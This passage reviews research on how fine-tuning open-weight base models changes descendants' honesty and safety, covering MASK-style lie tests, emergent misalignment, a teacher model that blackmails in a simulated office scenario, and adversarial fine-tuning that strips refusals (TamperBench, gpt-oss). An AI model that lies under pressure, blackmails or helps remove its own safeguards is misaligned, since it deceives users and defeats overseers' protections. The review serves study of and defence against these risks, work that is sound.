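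One of the testers' 1,500 items concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They ask the model three times, in neutral terms, whether the rate was above 5%, and add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation where a false statement would serve another goal. A judge identifies the position taken in each answer, and a program compares them. The model has lied if it puts the rate above 5% when asked neutrally but below 5% under pressure. If it puts the rate below 5% both times, it is wrong but honest.

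The honesty score is the share of items on which the model doesn't lie. Evasive answers and items without a consistent belief don't count as lies, so a descendant too damaged to hold any consistent belief would get a perfect score.

The testers don't need the neutral questions for one group of items. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes these as situations in which private instructions give the model certain facts but encourage it to tell the user something false. Since the model has been given the facts, a false answer is unlikely to come from ignorance.

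### How a descendant can become more accurate and less honest

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its product manuals and examples of persuasive sales talk. The model learns facts from the manuals and, from the sales talk, to say whatever helps close a sale. The table gives invented results for 100 items.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 60 | 75 |
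| Wrong belief | 20 | 15 |
| No consistent belief | 20 | 10 |
| Lies under pressure | 20 | 35 |
| Honesty score | 80 | 65 |

Accuracy rises by 15 points and honesty falls by 15. A small part of the fall occurs because the model has more beliefs to contradict. If it still lied about 25% of them, it would tell 22.5 lies instead of 20. The rest occurs because the model lies about a larger share of its beliefs, roughly 39% instead of 25%. Reporting lies as a share of beliefs separates the two causes.

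Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Most of these models came from different developers with different training methods, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning changes a particular base model.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer example in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions, with and without bad medical advice amounting to 5% of that data. The descendant trained with the bad advice scored higher on the general knowledge test MMLU, at 69.7% against 64.5%. It also behaved deceptively more often on DeceptionBench, which compares a model's belief with its written reasoning and final answer. It did so on 45 of 180 questions (25.0%), against 34 (18.9%) for the other descendant. A difference of 11 questions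 could be chance, but the example shows why a better knowledge score does not guarantee honesty.

### Giving several base models the same bad data

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior caused by narrow bad training data. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect and found that deception rose by 23 percentage points, more than any of the other five measures.

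Hu and colleagues looked for the same effect in open-weight models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct and incorrect versions of the same kinds of data. Its honesty score on the MASK items that supply the facts was 55.1 after training on correct medical data and 38.0 after training on incorrect medical data. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3.

They then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. Which model looks more fragile depends on the baseline. Llama looks like the better parent when the descendants are compared with the original models. With 1% bad advice, its honesty score was 8% below the original's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 25% below. However, the ordinary data alone had raised Llama's honesty considerably. With 2% bad advice, Llama scored only 10% below the original model but around 40% below a descendant trained on the ordinary data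 alone. Qwen with 1% bad advice scored a little over 30% below its own descendant trained on the ordinary data alone.

The DeceptionBench results are inconclusive. Hu and colleagues infer that Qwen becomes more deceptive with 2% bad data and Llama only with about 30%. But Qwen's increase was seven questions out of 180, and with 50% bad data Llama's deception rate was back within a point of its rate with clean data.

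Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a progeny test of honesty in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight instruction-tuned base models on each of 13 bad datasets, most of them containing wrong advice on subjects such as cars, careers, law and science, which gave 104 descendants with one seed each. They measured deception with 400 MASK items, excluding any on subjects that appeared in the training data. The table also gives the rise in hallucination, which here means false answers to factual questions without pressure to lie.

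| Base model | Own deception rate (%) | Average rise (points) | Implied average for descendants (%) | Rise in hallucination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1 | 35.3 | 75 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7 | 34.5 | 75 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0 | 23.7 | 70 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4 | 17.8 | 74 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2 | 14.1 | 71 | 18.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8 | 27.3 | 85 | 50.5 |
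| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3 | 0.2 | 63 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3 | 12.3 | 83 | 0.1 |

The fourth column is approximate because the base models' own rates include the excluded questions. Even so, a base model's own score is little help in choosing a parent here, since Kendall's τ between the second and fourth columns is about −0.07. The two Gemma 3 models deceived least before fine-tuning, but their descendants deceived more often than those of Llama or either Qwen3 model.

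Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of honesty declining after fine-tuning without a loss of accuracy. Its descendants gave false answers to ordinary factual questions no more often than it did, but under pressure they contradicted the facts 12 points more often.

In Domingues and colleagues' study, judges compared each answer with a fact the researchers supplied. The researchers didn't ask the models what they believed, so a model that had never learned the fact could look deceptive. This can't explain the whole rise, because deception increased almost as much on items that gave the model the facts. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained on the same prompts with good answers. This reduced deception on average, so the increase comes from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself. The judges agreed with human labels less on deception than on most other behaviors.

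### Whether base models differ consistently

Domingues and colleagues ranked the eight models by their average change across deception, hallucination and six other behaviors. Different datasets usually gave similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between pairs, but the correlation between the rankings from bad mathematics and bad medical data was only 0.33. Overall susceptibility still looks like a fairly stable property of a base model, at least for this kind of fine-tuning.

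The correlation between the deception ranking and the overall ranking was 0.90 after training on wrong science answers, 0.12 after bad medical data and −0.19 after insecure code. The overall ranking is usually similar from one dataset to another, so the deception ranking probably changes a good deal. This looks like an interaction between the base model and the fine-tuning recipe, although some of it could be noise because each combination was run with only one seed.

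The two most resistant models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, may have learned less from the fine-tuning, since the same recipe can affect one base model much less than another. One of the datasets trains models to hallucinate, and the researchers tested whether the models also hallucinated on subjects missing from the data. Ministral's hallucination rate rose almost as far as it could, while Gemma-4-31B's and Qwen3.8-27B's hardly moved. The test used only 23 questions, but a similar one with 71 questions on flattering users gave much the same result for these two models. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the adapters could change attention in only 16 of its 64 layers.

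*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B generally rose as the model fitted its bad training data more closely. Comparing base models after the same number of steps could therefore penalize the model that learns fastest. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 without becoming detectably misaligned, but was badly misaligned by the end. A panel that stopped at step 8 would have missed the misalignment.

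Schreiber and Goldstein also provide the best evidence on how much results vary between random seeds. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure and secure code, with two seeds, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences covering deception, violence and other topics. Insecure code made only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B significantly more misaligned than secure code with both seeds, and it did so for three other models with just one seed. Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, lost 1.0 point on a 10-point scale with the first seed and 2.1 with the second. Among the five models that showed any effect, the typical standard deviation between seeds was about 0.7 points.

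The two studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, although the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and saw large effects in some small ones. Domingues and colleagues used more provocative questions and more varied datasets, so both results could be right.

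Very few studies compare base models on honesty proper, and none meets all the requirements of a progeny test. Hu and colleagues used a test built around belief, but with only a few base models. Domingues and colleagues had a good panel, but they asked no belief questions and did not repeat runs with different seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their runs, but their score for open-weight models mixes deception with other behaviors. A full progeny test would fine-tune many base models with the same recipes, including ordinary ones, using several seeds for each. It would then give every descendant both the neutral questions and the pressure prompts, because fine-tuning can change what a model believes as well as what it says.

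### Attention heads that descendants keep

Another approach is to look for parts of a model that support truthful answers and check whether fine-tuning preserves them. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, studied attention heads, the small components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current position. A model has hundreds of them. The researchers gave models a passage, a question and an answer that either agreed with the passage or didn't. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart using only the head's output at the end of the answer. The classifier's accuracy on new examples is the head's Truth Score.

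The researchers compared Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with descendants that can also process images. When the test data were similar, a parent's Truth Scores correlated with its descendant's at about 0.77 to 0.98 across heads. When parent and descendant were tested on different data, the correlations in the Vicuna family were still 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. A likely reason is that fine-tuning barely changed the attention weights. The average difference was about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

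This is good evidence that descendants inherit a mechanism, but not yet that they inherit honesty. A high Truth Score means that a head's output contains the relevant information, but the model may not use it. Vicuna correctly judged whether answers were factual or hallucinated only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Cao and colleagues found something similar for refusal, where descendants still represented a request as harmful but complied anyway. A correlation also doesn't show a loss shared by every head. If fine-tuning lowered all the scores by 10 points, the correlation would still be 1.

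The scores also measure faithfulness to a passage, which may be false. One of the datasets pairs images with misleading captions, and in the text-only version Choi and colleagues counted the answer that matched the caption as correct. When they strengthened the high-scoring heads in a Llama 2 chat model and tested it on TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, its truthfulness hardly changed, going from 56.4% to 56.9% with the parent's Truth Scores and to 55.4% with the model's own.

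A more direct test would measure Truth Scores in descendants that have become dishonest, such as those made by Hu and colleagues. If the scores were unchanged, they would be useless as a quick substitute for testing honesty.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire dishonesty from a teacher whose weights it doesn't share. In one set of experiments on "hereditary traits", the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, was only pretrained and denied about 1%. After fine-tuning on Qwen's answers to about 20,000 general prompts, the student denied about 35%.

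Filtering the data didn't prevent this. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers as touching on sensitive Chinese topics, and the 35% comes from a student trained without those 4. Nobody yet knows how the student picks up the habit, though it may come from answers about politics in general. The test also can't show whether the student was contradicting facts it still knew or had come to believe the denials.

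A student's base model seems to affect which traits it picks up from its teacher. Another teacher, Gemma-4-31B, resorted to blackmail almost every time in a simulated office scenario. Training an Nvidia Nemotron model on Gemma's answers to general prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26% (21% to 31% across three seeds). After the same training, the pretrained-only Qwen3.5-9B had a blackmail rate of 0% to 1%.

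A student's behavior can still be a clue to its teacher's. If students of one teacher develop a habit that is absent from their training examples, and students of other teachers don't, the first teacher probably has that habit. Someone could investigate a model available only through an online service by training students on its answers to harmless questions. If the students behave well, that would be weak evidence that the teacher does too, as the blackmail results show.

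Even a small share of a teacher's answers in the fine-tuning recipe can greatly change the student's honesty. In the experiments with Llama, adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the student's denial rate to 48%, while adding the same questions with answers from Gemma-3-27B, a more honest model, lowered it to about 5%. Those questions were only 3% of the training data, so two recipes that look nearly identical could put the same base model at opposite ends of a ranking.

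## Adversarial fine-tuning and the worst descendant

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to remove a model's safeguards or add a harmful ability. If 3% of the training data can determine how honest a descendant is, an attacker has many ways to produce a harmful one. The attacker can try many training recipes and keep the most harmful result.

The average descendant matters most for accidental harm, but deliberate misuse takes only one harmful descendant. Its maker can publish it for others to download, and nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves can download a modified version from a more skilled team. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people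 have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### How the worst result depends on the search

The worst descendant's score depends on the number of descendants as well as on the base model. If descendants' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the worst score is expected to be 1.5 standard deviations worse than the mean among 10 descendants, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000.

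The table applies these figures to two invented base models, A and B. A's descendants refuse 75% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and B's refuse 78%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Descendants made | Expected lowest refusal rate, A (%) | Expected lowest refusal rate, B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
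| 100 | 62.5 | 52.9 |
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 45.6 |

B's advantage is almost gone with two descendants. With a hundred, the refusal rate of B's worst descendant is about 10 points lower than that of A's worst, so someone worried about misuse should prefer A despite its lower average.

The size of the search also matters when researchers compare families they found online. In Han and Takahashi's census, Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tuned derivatives and OLMo-2-1B had 6. Suppose both families had the same average refusal rate and a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst Llama derivative's refusal rate would be about 19 points lower than the worst OLMo derivative's, on average, because the Llama family has more derivatives.

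Real attackers can copy methods that worked on other models and adjust their settings after each attempt, so ten attempts by an expert may do more damage than a hundred recipes drawn at random. Scores also have limits. A refusal rate, for example, can't fall below zero, so long searches on several weak models may all reach about the same score.

The worst descendant in a search looks worse than it is, because it was selected partly for scoring badly by chance. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. The worst of 40 attempts would score 12.6 points below the mean, but its true score would be only about 9.3 points below. Researchers can remove this bias by testing the selected descendant again on new requests.

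### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. An automated search ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, about 7,500 in all. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

Two of the nine attacks are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. Six are fine-tuning on harmful data, sometimes combined with tricks from adversarial prompting. The ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs but doesn't change the weights, so it produces no descendant.

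The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model complies with harmful requests and when its answers are specific and convincing. For each model and attack, the researchers kept the trial with the highest score, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

This limit excludes broken models from the results. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful after one attack scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would probably be of little use to a criminal. But the choice of limit affects the findings, because when Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two small Qwen3 models.

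The limit is also hard to apply exactly. A model that gets 45% of the questions right may lose only 4.5 points, but the researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so its score has a standard error of about 2 points. Some models near the limit must have passed or failed by chance.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case and between 0.82 and 0.85 on average across the malicious attacks. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar averages across the 21 models, from 0.76 to 0.84, so even the least effective kind worked nearly as well as the most effective.

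Larger models offered no more protection in a preliminary test with 30 trials each. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same series scored 0.81 and 0.83.

The defended models did little better. The CRL defense reduced harm after ordinary fine-tuning from the undefended model's 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. The TAR defense lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 but made the model much less useful. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

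### Instruction tuning in two model series

Hossain and colleagues also compared pretrained-only models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the Qwen3 series, the instruction-tuned versions were generally less harmful after an attack. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, while its pretrained-only version averaged 0.84. In the Llama 3 series, they were usually more harmful. The difference was clearest in the 1-billion-parameter model and very small in the two larger ones.

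The harmfulness score combines willingness with competence, which helps explain the reversal. After the attacks, instruction-tuned Qwen3 models refused more often than their pretrained-only versions and gave worse answers to harmful requests. Instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often as their pretrained-only versions but seemed to give better answers. A base model's descendants could therefore score worse because instruction tuning had made the model more useful in general, even if it retained as much of its tendency to refuse as its rivals did.

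Instruction tuning had opposite effects in the two series, so a developer can't assume that an instruction-tuned release will be harder or easier to misuse than a pretrained-only one. Two series are too few to show why the effects differed.

### When every base model fails

The worst-case scores of the undefended 7–8 billion parameter models span only 0.04, so repeating the experiment could easily change their order. If we treat the trials in a search as independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of 40 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.024. The worst-case scores from two searches on the same model would then typically differ by nearly 0.03.

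A strong attack can also hide real differences between base models. If one model's safeguards are twice as hard to remove as another's, but the attack removes both, the final scores will be nearly equal and the intraclass correlation will fall toward zero.

The shared weakness is still real. Each of these models would have a parental value close to zero, but the average itself should worry anyone deciding whether to release or use one. A progeny test that reported only parental values or a ranking would omit that average, which is its most important result.

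### The effort needed to break a model

The effort needed to make a base model's descendants cross a fixed limit is a more informative measure. Suppose 20% of random attempts break one base model and 1% break another. On average, the first model takes 5 attempts to break and the second takes 100. After 40 attempts, the first has almost certainly failed, while the second has a 33% chance of having failed. After 400 attempts, the second's chance is 98%, so a comparison of worst cases would show hardly any difference between the models, even though the second takes 20 times as many attempts to break on average.

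An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that a weaker attack can reveal a large difference between base models that a stronger one hides. They limited the number of training steps and used far less harmful data, then tuned the settings of a defense called Booster to resist this attack. The tuning reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defense in the experiment scored at least 0.82.

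Researchers can measure effort by the number of attempts, training steps, examples, compute or hours of skilled work, and these measures may rank base models differently. A base model might break after very few training steps but only with data that are hard to get. If no attempt breaks a model, researchers should record the effort required as greater than the amount they used, since dropping the model from the results would make the group look weaker than it is.

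Developers of a defense tend to report more resistance than others can confirm. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defenses, the best resist for only several hundred steps. One reason is that the result depends heavily on the settings, and developers testing their own defense may not search hard for settings that defeat it.

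Even a large increase in effort may cost an attacker little money. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $50 an attempt, the two invented models would cost an average of $250 and $5,000 to break. The higher cost might deter a hobbyist but not an organized group, and the hobbyist could download the group's model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make undoing them burdensome.

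### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A determined attacker might spend a large budget on one model instead of trying many cheap recipes. OpenAI simulated such an attacker before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has technical expertise and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

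They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They also trained descendants to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

One of the biology tests shows how misleading a base model's own score can be. The released model scored 0 on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. (Most of their other biology tests used harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so refusal made less difference there.)

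Wallace and colleagues compared the descendants with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. Fine-tuning helped little, partly because the released model hadn't refused any of the tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

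An attacker can also let one descendant try the same task repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone looking for weaknesses in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most of the tests, at least one of the existing models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before that fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing it. The findings contributed to OpenAI's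 decision to release the model.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the three rival models, so they compared gpt-oss's fine-tuned descendants with the rivals themselves. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk. But the comparison would mislead someone choosing the base model with the least dangerous descendants.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is compared only with existing models, a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

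Few developers have published anything similar. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse but usually leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the model had never learned the dangerous material, the attacker would have to find that material and train the model on it.

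In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design and the same amount of text, but filtered differently. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strongest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main pretraining set. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

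The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats and tested what the models had learned with questions about related but less sensitive biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards the researchers added to other models after pretraining. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

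This is close to a controlled progeny test, because the base models differed in little except the filter and their descendants faced the same attacks. It is good evidence that a pretraining decision can make a base model's descendants less dangerous, even when the people fine-tuning it want them to be more dangerous.

The protection has several limits, however:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, as a search tool might. Another type of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.
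- The models were small and not very capable. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the four-option biology questions correctly. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more thorough filtering.
- Filtering seems to work for broad areas of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A descendant of a filtered model might be perfectly willing to help and just not know how.

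The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological text from the pretraining data and roughly halved how much it used of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, after training o4-mini to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well in biology. However, halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, and the models probably differed in other ways.

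### Kimi K3.1 Pro

It is even less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills.

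Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

Moonshot may not have removed the material from pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the announcement that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the model may have kept whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking during pretraining, and we could learn little from the results in *Deep Ignorance* about how well the removal will last.

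As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro after fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the base model's hacking ability on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that AISI tested the base model as released, through Moonshot's online service, and that the model didn't refuse any of the tasks.

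Since the model refused nothing in those tests, an attacker would gain little by removing refusal. Moonshot could test how easily fine-tuning restores the missing skill by giving the same cybersecurity training to the released model and to the version that scored 90.5%, if it kept that version. If the 9.5-point gap closed after a short run, removing the skill would provide little protection against anyone able to fine-tune a model of this size. If the gap persisted through long training with several recipes, the case for filtering would be much stronger.

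### What a release framework asks of developers

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 as a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They argue that a developer assessing an open-weight release must reason about a distribution of possible downstream variants, because other people will modify the model in ways the developer can't control.

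The framework asks developers to:

- estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards;
- simulate tampering before release, and test the model's most dangerous abilities after adversarial fine-tuning;
- give auditors full access to the weights;
- compare the results with tools and models that people can already get;
- repeat the affected tests after any major change to the training data, methods, design or type of release.

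The results place the model in one of three risk zones. Developers can release the weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its possible modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the middle zone, they should open access in stages or limit it to approved users. If the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of ability in biological or cyber attacks, they should suspend the release.

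Tse and colleagues also recommend that an open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model would. They give an example of a staged release, in which Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

A progeny test could supply much of what the framework requires, since it measures a distribution of variants. But the framework doesn't say how many attempts a worst-case test should include or how much developers should spend on it. A company that tries ten fine-tuning recipes will usually find less harm than one that tries a thousand, so a requirement to find the worst case rewards developers who don't look hard. A minimum budget for the test would reduce that incentive.

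The framework does offer a basis for setting a budget. It describes four kinds of people who might misuse a model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A developer could set a separate budget for each of the three groups able to modify a model and report which of them succeeded.

Simulated tampering can give only a lower bound on the worst behavior, because the worst possible descendant is at least as harmful as the worst one that testers found and may be much more harmful. Tse and colleagues say instead that it gives a tighter upper bound than standard tests do.

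### What a finite panel can't rule out

In February 2026, the machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe," as Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

Sample size is part of the difficulty for a progeny test. If 40 random attempts all fail to break a base model, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 failed attempts, it could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if a thousand people each made one attempt, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

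Even this calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the ones in the panel. Attackers may invent new methods, collect better data, or combine fine-tuning with merging, compression or search tools. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering often fail against others, and that testing every combination would take too much computing. Running more attempts therefore reduces uncertainty about known methods but provides almost no evidence about unknown ones.

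The objection applies only to good results, though. If a panel produces a harmful descendant, the recipes don't need to be representative, because one example proves that the attack is possible. The effort that attack took is also an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since later methods can only reduce it. Developers can't withdraw the weights after release, so they benefit from finding such a failure beforehand, when they can still delay the release, restrict access or retrain the model.

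A panel that finds no failure can still support a narrower claim if its designers decide in advance which attackers it represents. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. For example, OpenAI's simulated attacker had a seven-figure budget and expert staff, while the automated searches in *TamperBench* represent someone with much less money but many recipes to try. If a base model withstood both, its developer could say which attackers had failed and how much they had spent, though the model would not be safe against everyone.
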